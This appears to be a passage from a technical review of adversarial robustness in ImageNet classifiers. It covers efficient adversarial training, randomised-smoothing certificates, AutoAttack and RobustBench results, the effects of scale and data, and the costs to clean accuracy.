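"Adversarial Training for Free!" (Shafahi et al., 2019) uses the backward pass that training already needs to update the perturbation as well. Continuing backpropagation through the first layer to the input gives the gradient for the pixels, so one pass can update both the network and the perturbation. Because each pass allows only one attack step, the method trains on the same batch m times in a row, improving the perturbation each time, and divides the number of epochs by m. The next batch starts from the perturbation left by the previous one.

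Increasing the number of repetitions, m, improves robustness at first but always lowers clean accuracy. At ε = 2, m = 2 gave 71.2% clean accuracy and 36.3% accuracy under a 100-step untargeted attack. Robustness was highest at m = 4, with 64.4% clean accuracy and 43.4% under attack. At m = 8, both were lower, at 58.1% and 40.0%.

*Fast is better than free* reduced training time further with one-step adversarial examples computed from a random starting point. Each batch needs two backward passes, one for the perturbation and one for the parameters, but training takes 15 epochs instead of 92. Training starts with small images and moves to larger ones, uses a learning rate that rises and then falls, and does part of the arithmetic at lower precision. The table compares ResNet-50 models under untargeted PGD.

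| Training method | ε | Clean images | Under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12 hours |
| Free, m = 4 | 2 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52 hours |
| Fast | 4 | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12 hours |
| Free, m = 4 | 4 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52 hours |
| Two-step PGD | 4 | 64.1% | 36.3% | 174 hours |

The last row comes from Shafahi and colleagues, who used different graphics cards and tested without the ten random restarts used for the other rows. Ordinary multi-step training, even with only two PGD steps, gave better results than the faster methods on both clean and attacked images. A larger network can make up the difference. Free training of a ResNet-152 reached 64.4% accuracy on clean images and 36.0% under attack. It took about 2.4 times as long as free training of the ResNet-50, but still less time than the two-step method.

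Much of the fast method's saving comes from its shorter schedule and lower precision, which can also speed up multi-step training. On CIFAR-10, *Fast is better than free* used both in seven-step PGD training, which cut the time from 83 hours to 69 minutes. That model kept 50.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 46.1% for the fast method, which took 12 minutes. One-step training also risks catastrophic overfitting.

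### Penalising curvature directly

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the curvature behind gradient masking. They measured it as the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget:

γ = max |J(X + δ) − J(X) − δ·∇J(X)|.

On CIFAR-10, γ was around 10 in networks trained with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 in those trained with four or more. For any allowed perturbation,

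|J(X + δ) − J(X)| ≤ |δ·∇J(X)| + γ.

If both terms on the right are small, no perturbation can raise the loss much. Qin's group added both to the ordinary loss on clean images, evaluating them at the perturbation where the linear approximation is least accurate. Finding this perturbation still takes several gradient steps, but fewer than ordinary adversarial training needs, and training on ImageNet was five times faster on 128 Google TPU cores. A ResNet-152 trained this way had 47% accuracy at ε = 4 under a strong untargeted attack. The test used 1,000 images, so sampling error alone is about ±3 percentage points.

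### From targeted attacks at ε = 16 to untargeted attacks at ε = 4

The 47% can't be compared directly with feature denoising's 42.6%, because the two figures come from different tests. Kannan's and Xie's groups used a budget of 16 and aimed each attack at one randomly chosen class. Shafahi's group used untargeted attacks, which are harder to defend against, and explained that researchers typically use smaller budgets for them. An untargeted attack with a budget of only ε = 2 left an undefended ResNet-50 with 0.05% accuracy. The budget of 4 later became standard for ImageNet in the RobustBench ranking.

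The two changes pull in opposite directions. Write U(ε) for a model's accuracy under the best possible untargeted attack and T(ε) for its accuracy under the best possible attack on a randomly assigned target class. Then

U(16) ≤ T(16) and U(16) ≤ U(4).

The first inequality holds because an untargeted attacker may choose any wrong class, including the assigned one. The second holds because a budget of 16 includes every perturbation that a budget of 4 allows. Neither determines whether T(16) or U(4) is larger, so no fixed correction converts one into the other. A model could withstand attacks meant to make it label a husky as a teapot at ε = 16, yet still confuse two breeds of sled dog under attack at ε = 4.

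Some papers also report the attacker's success rate. For targeted attacks, Qin and colleagues count only the images that the model classifies as the target class. Subtracting this rate from 100% overstates accuracy, because the remainder includes images that the model put in some other wrong class. The difference was small in Engstrom's test, where 98.6% of images received the target class and 0.6% the correct one. It can be much larger for a robust model, because attacks often fail to produce the target class but the model still misclassifies a third or more of clean images.

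## Robustness guarantees from adding random noise

When Tramèr and colleagues introduced Ensemble Adversarial Training in 2017, they had to evaluate it by experiment because formal guarantees at ImageNet's scale seemed "out of reach". Others had already proved such guarantees for small perturbations on MNIST. Within two years, randomised smoothing provided a guarantee for ImageNet too. This method classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. However, its guarantee holds only for perturbations of limited L2 length and covers only a small part of the usual per-pixel budget.

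The most direct way to get a guarantee is to check mathematically whether any allowed perturbation changes a network's prediction. For networks of rectified linear units this problem is NP-complete, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, so exact checks quickly become infeasible as networks grow. Faster methods that overestimate a perturbation's effect gave guarantees too weak to be useful on large networks. The proof behind randomised smoothing uses only how often the network gives each answer under noise, so it doesn't require analysing the network itself.

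### Voting over noisy copies

Mathias Lecuyer's group used smoothing to train the first ImageNet classifier with a guarantee, but their proof understated how robust it was. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact radius that the method can guarantee. They start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest, where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

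Every pixel value gets its own normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives its most common answer with probability p_A and its second most common with probability p_B. Then no perturbation with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer of g. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the value that a standard normal variable stays below 90% of the time.

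With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. If p_A rises to 0.99 and p_B falls to 0.01, the radius grows to 1.16. These lengths assume pixels scaled to 0–1. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, about 300 times the radius of 0.64. An ordinary network does badly on images with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

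### Why the answer cannot change

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Shifting the image by a perturbation δ also shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof assumes only that f classifies a share p_A of the original cloud as A, and it bounds how small that share could become in the shifted cloud.

The worst possible f would answer B exactly where the shift adds the most probability. For two normal distributions that differ only by a shift, the ratio of their densities depends only on the position along the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and answers B for everything beyond it. To give A its share p_A of the original cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the image. After the shift, A's share is

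Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

A's worst-case share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the radius formula for p_B = 1 − p_A. In the example, the worst-case boundary is 0.64 from the image, so a perturbation must be at least that long to cut A's share from 90% to 50%. A perturbation of length 0.3 could cut it to about 75%.

The argument makes no assumption about f and does not depend on a particular attack or on whether the network's gradients are informative, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius, because some classifier with the same probabilities fails just beyond it. The certificate is still in use, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that it applies to any classifier without modification.

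### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound on its probability. They set the bound so that the chance of a false certificate was at most 0.1% per image. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound is about 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.63, compared with 0.64 if p_A were known to be exactly 0.9.

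The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the maximum is about 3.2σ. A large radius therefore requires strong noise, which destroys detail that the classifier needs.

Certifying one ImageNet image with a ResNet-50 took 110 seconds on one graphics card. Predicting a label without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image, but the classifier abstains when the vote is too close. With σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which cannot change the true majority but may bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier keeps abstaining.

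### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least r. Apart from the small chance of error, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy for perturbations up to that length, whereas testing with attacks gives an upper bound. The definition requires a correct label because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and a wrong prediction can also be stable.

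Cohen's ResNet-50 reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. The largest later improvement came from removing the noise before classification. Hadi Salman and colleagues tried this in 2020 with denoisers trained for the purpose and reached 33% at radius 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71.1% at the same radius using a diffusion model and an ordinary classifier, both already trained by others.

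Smoothing adds the same kind of noise that a diffusion model learns to remove. At step t of the model's noising process, the image is scaled by √α_t and the noise has variance 1 − α_t. The defence picks the step at which

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t,

scales the noisy image by √α_t and runs the denoiser once. The denoiser and classifier together act as f, so the proof applies unchanged. DiffPure, which also cleans images with a diffusion model, comes with no such proof.

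Running the denoiser once worked better than running the full sequence of random denoising steps, which produces sharper images but tends to add details that were not in the original. Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, a classifier was 72.3% accurate on images denoised by a standard diffusion model and 60.1% accurate on images denoised by a model trained only on that noise level.

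Some of the gain over earlier work probably comes from the classifier, which was trained on more data than ImageNet. In the CIFAR-10 tests, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 63.0% with a classifier trained on extra data and 55.7% with one trained without it.

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) aimed to make the classifier robust to the denoiser's mistakes. They adjusted the noise added to each training image so that the denoised image misled the classifier more, then trained the classifier on the denoised images. The table gives certified accuracy, with the same model's clean accuracy in brackets.

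| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) | 29% (68%) |

The last column uses only 100 test images, so the 74% has a range of roughly 65% to 83% from sampling error alone. It may be no better than the 71.1%, which comes from 1,000 images. But the advantage at radius 3.0 is too large for sampling error to explain.

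Carlini et al. claim the best results up to radius 2, but their own comparison shows this only at 0.5 and 1.0. An earlier method that trained networks directly on noisy images did slightly better at 1.5 and 2.0, and much better at 3.0 (23.4%).

Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy. Carlini's classifier labelled 88.6% of clean images correctly without smoothing. The smoothed version reached 82.8% with σ = 0.25, 77.1% with σ = 0.5 and 60.0% with σ = 1.0. With σ = 0.25, it cannot certify a radius of 1.0 for any image, because 10,000 noisy copies allow a radius of at most 0.8.

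### Choosing the noise for each image

No single noise level σ works well at both small and large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second network to set σ for each image. An attacker might then perturb the image to change σ, so the choice of σ needs its own certificate. The method therefore smooths the second network as well, and the final certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii.

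On ImageNet, this method gave 60.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0, compared with 55.8% and 41.0% for the best earlier method of this kind. But a plain model with σ fixed at 0.5 did better in the same tests, with 64.4% and 52.4%, and it stayed ahead at 1.5. At 2.0 that model certified nothing, while the new method certified 17.0% and a plain model with σ = 1.0 certified 24.0%. The new method's advantage is that one model covers the whole range, though it needed about 60% more computation in tests on CIFAR-10.

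*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation needed for sampling by using a locally linear approximation of the network to calculate the effect of noise. It reports certification nearly ten times faster.

### Guarantees without noise

Lipschitz networks can be certified with a single run and no sampling, so the certificate has no sampling error. They are designed so that the vector of class scores never changes by more than L times the L2 length of a change in the input. If the top score leads the next by a margin m, the prediction is safe within a radius of m/(√2·L). With L = 1 and m = 0.7, that radius is about 0.5.

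It is difficult to keep L small without losing accuracy. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a network with two billion parameters, mostly from operations that preserve distances exactly. It certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1, with 41.0% clean accuracy. A second model, trained for the smaller radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), certified 41.2%. Smoothing certified 54.3% at radius 1 in Carlini's tests, so adding noise still gives far better results on ImageNet, if the user can accept the sampling and the small chance of error.

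### What an L2 radius covers in pixels

Most ImageNet attacks limit the change to each pixel value, not the L2 length of the whole change. If every one of d values changes by ε, the L2 length is ε√d. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388, so changing every value by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.1. A certified L2 radius of 0.5 covers a uniform change of only 0.33/255, about a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

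The same radius also covers some changes that a budget of 4 forbids, such as changing a single value by 127 steps.

Larger certified radii give some protection under a per-pixel budget. Changing every pixel value by one step produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.52. At a radius of 1.5, just below this, Carlini's model certified 38.1% of images and Hedayatnia's certified 56%. A radius of 3.0 almost covers changes of two steps. Neither paper reports results near 6.1, the radius needed for four steps (ε = 4).

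Sampling more copies won't close the gap. With σ = 1.0, certifying a radius of 6.1 would require about 12 billion noisy copies, all given the same label, because p_A must be so close to 1. Labelling them at the speed of Cohen's experiment would take about five months per image. With 100,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

Other kinds of noise don't help much either. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied symmetric, continuous noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each pixel value. They proved that the largest per-pixel change it can certify is at most

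(σ / (2√2·√d)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

For σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the largest guarantee that any noise of this kind could give is about 0.73/255, less than twice the 0.42/255 that normally distributed noise gives.

The proof considers a classifier that depends only on the sum of an image's d pixel values. Adding ε to every value raises the sum by εd. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each value mostly cancels, so its standard deviation in the sum is only σ√d. The increase equals this standard deviation when ε is σ/√d, which shrinks as images gain pixels.

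Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images can tolerate more noise, so σ can grow with resolution. Doubling an image's width and height lets a classifier average blocks of four pixels, which halves the noise, so σ can double. The certified L2 radius then doubles, but so does √d, so the certified change per pixel stays the same.

These limits apply to what anyone can prove from the class probabilities alone. A smoothed network may well withstand larger per-pixel perturbations than its certificate covers, since its decision boundary is unlikely to be the worst possible one, but proving this would require more information about the network. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) named two possible approaches, reducing the dimension of the input and sampling from a second noise distribution, but found that researchers had done little to solve the problem.

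## How robust ImageNet classifiers are today

Certificates cover only a small part of a per-pixel budget of ε = 4, so what is known about robustness at that budget comes from running attacks. The best published result appears to be in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), where Wang, Li and colleagues adversarially trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. The network classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, and 71.0% under AutoAttack, the standard test. An undefended ResNet-50 has 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget.

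### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020. It has fixed settings, so researchers cannot weaken the test by choosing a bad step size. It combines four attacks, and a model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all of them:

- Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss, which is PGD with a step size that shrinks when the loss stops rising.
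- APGD with a different loss, which aims at one wrong class at a time.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. It succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes random square blocks of the image and keeps each change that brings the model closer to an error.

The second attack's loss, the difference of logits ratio, avoids a known weakness of cross-entropy. In its untargeted form it is

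DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the true class has a logit of 8 and the next two classes have 5 and 2. The cross-entropy is about 0.05 and the DLR is −0.5. If a network multiplies all its logits by 100, the cross-entropy rounds to zero and its gradient disappears, which is how defensive distillation stopped early attacks. The DLR is still −0.5.

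AutoAttack can reverse a ranking based on plain PGD. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that the large version of XCiT, a type of transformer, had 52.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD, higher than the medium version. Under AutoAttack, the large version had 43.8% accuracy, below the medium version's 45.2%. Retraining the large version with a two-step attack raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 47.6%.

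### The RobustBench ranking

*RobustBench*, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain, ranks ImageNet models by running AutoAttack at ε = 4 on 5,000 validation images. It also offers the models for download. The table gives a selection from its list as of May 2026.

| Model | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | – | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, fast adversarial training | 2020 | 55.6% | 26.2% |
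| ResNet-50, Salman's group | 2020 | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| XCiT-L12 | 2022 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 2023 | 77.0% | 57.7% |
| Swin-L, ARES project | 2023 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| Swin-L, MIMIR | 2023 | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The top two models differ by 0.12 points, or six images, so their order means little. The billion-parameter network is not on the list, although it scores 11 points higher than the top model. The newest model anywhere in RobustBench dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

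RobustBench accepts only models whose gradients are generally non-zero, whose output involves no randomness, and which do not run an optimisation loop to classify an image. Defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. The rules exclude most of the input-cleaning defences of 2017, as well as DiffPure, so RobustBench mainly ranks adversarially trained networks.

### Why adaptive attacks are still necessary

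A fixed set of attacks can't expose the weaknesses of every defence, so guidelines that Carlini and others published in 2019 recommend adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence being tested. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, even though the defenders had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

One way to catch a weak attack is to modify the network slightly so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, and then see whether the attack finds one. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the attacks in the original evaluation failed this check.

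Some recent defences exploit a weakness in AutoAttack by giving the network an extra "dummy" class and training it to put adversarial images there. AutoAttack tries only to move an image away from its true class, so an image it moves successfully often ends up in the dummy class, where the defence catches it. Zhu (2026) shows that this greatly inflates measured robustness, and proposes an attack that pushes the image away from both classes, adjusting the weight on each as it runs.

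The robustness of MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the internal features of an already trained robust model, may have been slightly overestimated. Bunzel gives the MeanSparse version of Swin-L an AutoAttack accuracy of 62.1%, which would put it first, but RobustBench now lists it at 58.9%. Bunzel's figures for the best MeanSparse models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are also 2 to 3 points above RobustBench's. RobustBench aims to list the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, so the most likely explanation is that somebody found a better attack on MeanSparse. At 58.9%, the modified Swin-L is slightly less robust than the original.

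*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) describes a stronger general-purpose attack than AutoAttack. Its perturbations may exceed the budget during the search, as long as the final one is within it. On 105 robust models, it had higher success rates than AutoAttack with 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. Published robust accuracies are therefore probably a little too high even for ordinary adversarially trained models.

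Language-model agents can do some of this testing automatically. In early 2025, agents tested on the AutoAdvExBench benchmark broke up to three-quarters of simplified, textbook-style defences but only about a fifth of those in real research code. Models have since become much better at such work.

### Attacks that only query the model

Square Attack needs only the model's output scores, so it also works when gradients are missing or misleading. An attacker could use it on a commercial service that returns class probabilities. AutoAttack includes it mainly to expose models that withstand the other three attacks by masking their gradients.

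Queries alone are enough to find confident errors in today's robust ImageNet models. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for images on which two such models disagree. They assigned class A to one model and class B to the other, then looked for an image x that minimises

−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x).

The image came from BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from a list of numbers. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 lists at a time, moved its search towards those that worked best, and repeated this for up to 500 rounds, so each search needed at most about 11,000 images. Reznik and colleagues ran 2,688 searches over six pairs of models and obtained 991 of the 1,008 images they wanted. A few more searches supplied the rest.

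When two models confidently label the same picture differently, at least one is usually wrong. But these pictures are not altered photographs, so the result doesn't contradict the models' robust accuracy at ε = 4.

### Better architectures and training

Robust accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 25 points between 2020 and 2023 without extra training data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) separated several of the causes. It compared ViT, a standard vision transformer, with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, and made four changes one after another.

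The first change was to the stem, the part of the network that takes in the image. A standard ViT turns each patch of 16 × 16 pixels into a list of numbers in a single step, while a convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually through several small convolutions. The second change was to start from a network already trained to classify clean ImageNet photographs. The third was heavy augmentation, which blends training images together, pastes parts of one into another and erases random regions. The fourth was to train for 300 epochs instead of 50. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4, with clean accuracy in brackets.

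| Training, each row adding to the last | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Patch stem, random initial parameters | 37.1% (64.0%) | 31.8% (61.5%) |
| Convolutional stem | 37.6% (64.2%) | 34.4% (62.8%) |
| Clean pre-training | 42.2% (69.1%) | 44.3% (71.2%) |
| Heavy augmentation | 47.5% (69.1%) | 44.0% (69.9%) |
| 300 epochs | 49.5% (72.7%) | 48.1% (72.5%) |

Pre-training helped the transformer most, by 9.9 points, while heavy augmentation helped only ConvNeXt, by 5.3 points. The size of each gain depends on the order in which the changes were made. ConvNeXt's training failed when heavy augmentation was used from random parameters, so its gain from augmentation is partly due to pre-training. Pre-training on a larger set of photographs did not help further, which suggests that pre-training helps mainly by giving adversarial training an easier start.

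Architecture alone explains less than the ranking suggests. ConvNeXt-T is about the size of a ResNet-50, and with the basic recipe it was only about two points more robust than the best ResNet-50 on RobustBench. The other changes added 12 points. This comparison is rough because the two models were not trained identically, but it is consistent with the near tie between the fully trained ConvNeXt and ViT.

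Larger networks are more robust, as Kurakin's experiments of 2016 had suggested. These are RobustBench's figures for Singh's ConvNeXt models with a convolutional stem.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 million | 74.1% | 52.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 75.9% | 56.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 77.0% | 57.7% |

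The ratio of robust to clean accuracy, Kurakin's measure, rises from 0.68 to 0.75. The largest model was trained on less than half as many images as the second-largest, so the comparison between them probably understates the benefit of size.

In the ARES project, Chang Liu's group also trained for 300 epochs with strong augmentation, using a three-step attack. Robust accuracy again differed more by model size than by design. Swin, a transformer that compares image patches within small windows, reached 56.2% in its base size and 59.6% in its large size, while ConvNeXt reached 55.8% and 58.5%.

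Testing at a higher resolution also helps. Wang and colleagues list Singh's ConvNeXt-L at 57.7% with images 224 pixels wide and 59.4% with images 320 pixels wide. Singh and colleagues call this kind of gain surprising, because the attacker can change twice as many values by the same amount in the larger image.

### Web-scale data

Adversarial training on a billion images would take far too much computation with the usual recipe, so Wang and colleagues split it into two stages. In the long first stage, the network trains on images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels with a one-step attack. In the short second stage, it trains on full-size images with a three-step attack. Shrinking the images cut computation by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only two points. The second stage raised a ViT-B's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 39.3% to 52.5%.

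Web images come with captions instead of ImageNet labels. The network therefore learns to match each image to its caption. If hᵢ is the network's description of image i as a list of numbers, and tⱼ is a fixed text encoder's description of caption j, the loss for image i is

−log [exp(hᵢ · tᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(hᵢ · tⱼ / τ)].

This is the usual cross-entropy with the captions in the batch as the classes, and τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The full loss also matches captions to images. The attack perturbs the image to raise this loss, as PGD does with a loss computed from labels.

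The next table shows the group's results as it scaled up the model, the data and the training length. ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the usual ImageNet comes, has about 13 million images. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B are web collections of 400 million and about 1.3 billion images.

| Model | Added data | Images seen in first stage | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
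| ViT-B | None | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

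More varied data raised ViT-L's robust accuracy by 1.4 points at the same training length, and longer training added another 2.2. Replacing ViT-L with the bigger ViT-H gained only 0.2 points on ImageNet alone but 2.2 with the larger dataset, so very large models need more data to be worthwhile. The biggest gains came with the web collections, but the amount of data and the length of training increased together there, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

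The record model, ViT-g, is even larger than ViT-H and took 60% more computation to train. It reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.8% for ViT-H. Both models had a final round of training on images 336 pixels wide, which may account for a point or two of their lead over earlier models. In total, ViT-g took about 12 times as much computation to train as the ARES Swin-L.

### Scale without adversarial training

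Ordinary training on more data also makes models more resistant to some kinds of altered image. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests included colour changes, translucent geometric masks, pasted objects, blur and noise, and artistic versions of objects. On average, a tenfold increase in training data lowered the share of successful attacks by 3.2 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4.

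Larger models usually have more training data, so these two figures overlap. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, they found

success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters).

Here, training on ten times as much data improves results by only half a point. Data quality may matter more than quantity. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and failed on 10.3% of the altered images, slightly fewer than models trained on about 155 times as much data.

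None of these attacks used gradients or kept to a small budget, so the results are weak evidence about robustness at ε = 4. In Fenaux's transfer experiments at that budget, undefended ImageNet models still failed on most images under the strongest attack. So far, the evidence that scale makes models robust within the budget comes from models that also had adversarial training.

### The cost in clean accuracy

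Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel compiled this comparison for all 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench. Their clean accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than that of an ordinarily trained network with the same or the closest architecture. The largest gap was 20.5 points, while one robust model was 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinarily trained counterpart.

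The average accuracy gap between the robust models and the best ordinary classifier, CoCa, which reached 91.0%, was 17.9 points. This figure overstates the accuracy lost by making a model robust, because CoCa was trained on billions of additional images and 29 of the 30 robust models used none. Bunzel also gives 91.0% as the best result without extra data, which must be an error in the underlying records.

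The XCiT transformers allow a cleaner comparison, because the same group trained each size with and without adversarial training. Clean accuracy for the small, medium and large versions was 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7% with ordinary training and 72.3%, 74.0% and 73.8% with adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 9 points, or about a tenth of its original value.

Making a classifier robust may now reduce its clean accuracy less than it used to. The average clean accuracy of the robust models rose from 60.3% for those published in 2020 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, and ViT-g's 83.9% is above the median of the ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's comparison. But much of this rise comes from better architectures and more data, which also improve ordinary models.

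Another way to reduce the loss of clean accuracy is to combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS does this with a Swin-L and a ConvNeXt, and reaches 81.5% clean and 58.5% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Its clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher than that of the ARES Swin-L, and its robust accuracy is 1.1 points lower.

### Larger budgets and unfamiliar changes

All these robust accuracies are for ε = 4, and they fall quickly as the budget grows. With fast adversarial training, for example, a ResNet-50's robust accuracy was about 13 points lower at ε = 4 than at ε = 2. RobustBench has no ImageNet ranking for larger budgets, and the feature-denoising results at ε = 16 are for targeted attacks, which are easier to withstand.

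Models trained against a per-pixel limit are less robust when the attacker may concentrate the change in fewer pixels. The usual tests allow an L2 distance of 2 or an L1 distance of 75, with pixels scaled to 0–1. L1 distance is the sum of the changes across all pixels and their three colour channels, so 75 is enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white. The table gives the AutoAttack accuracy that Wang and colleagues report under all three limits. None of the models was trained on L2 or L1 attacks.

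| Model | ε = 4 | L2 distance 2 | L1 distance 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| Same model, 320-pixel images | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-g, DataComp-1B | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Scale and the convolutional stem both helped even more against attacks not used in training than against the one that was. With Singh's full recipe, the stem added only 0.9 points to ConvNeXt-T's accuracy at ε = 4, but about 10 points under each of the other two limits. A defence can therefore add little accuracy on the main benchmark and still help a lot against other types of attack.

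Adversarial training doesn't reliably help with natural corruptions such as fog, blur or low light. On RobustBench's ImageNet corruption tests, an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 had 36.1% accuracy, compared with 39.5% for a smaller ResNet-50 with standard training. The best model on the RobustBench list for these corruptions, a transformer designed to handle them, had 67.6%.

### Robust models and human judgement

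Robust networks rely more on visible parts of objects than ordinary ones do, so they may categorise pictures more as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with the 1,008 generated images on which two robust models disagreed. Sixty people each saw 168 of these images and chose between the two models' labels, such as "garbage truck" and "lion".

The four models used to create the images agreed with people 48.6–51.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The average over all four had to be 50% however good the models were, because every answer had to match exactly one of the two models. One model could have done much better than the others, but none did.

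The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to create the images. These models agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time on average, and the best did so 73.2% of the time. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. People also agreed on most of the images, so ambiguity doesn't explain the gap.

Adversarial training constrains a model's predictions only within a small distance of real photographs, so it does not directly constrain predictions on such pictures. Higher scores on the benchmark may not bring models closer to human judgement either. Among the 17 models, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often, although the sample may be too small to detect a moderate relationship.
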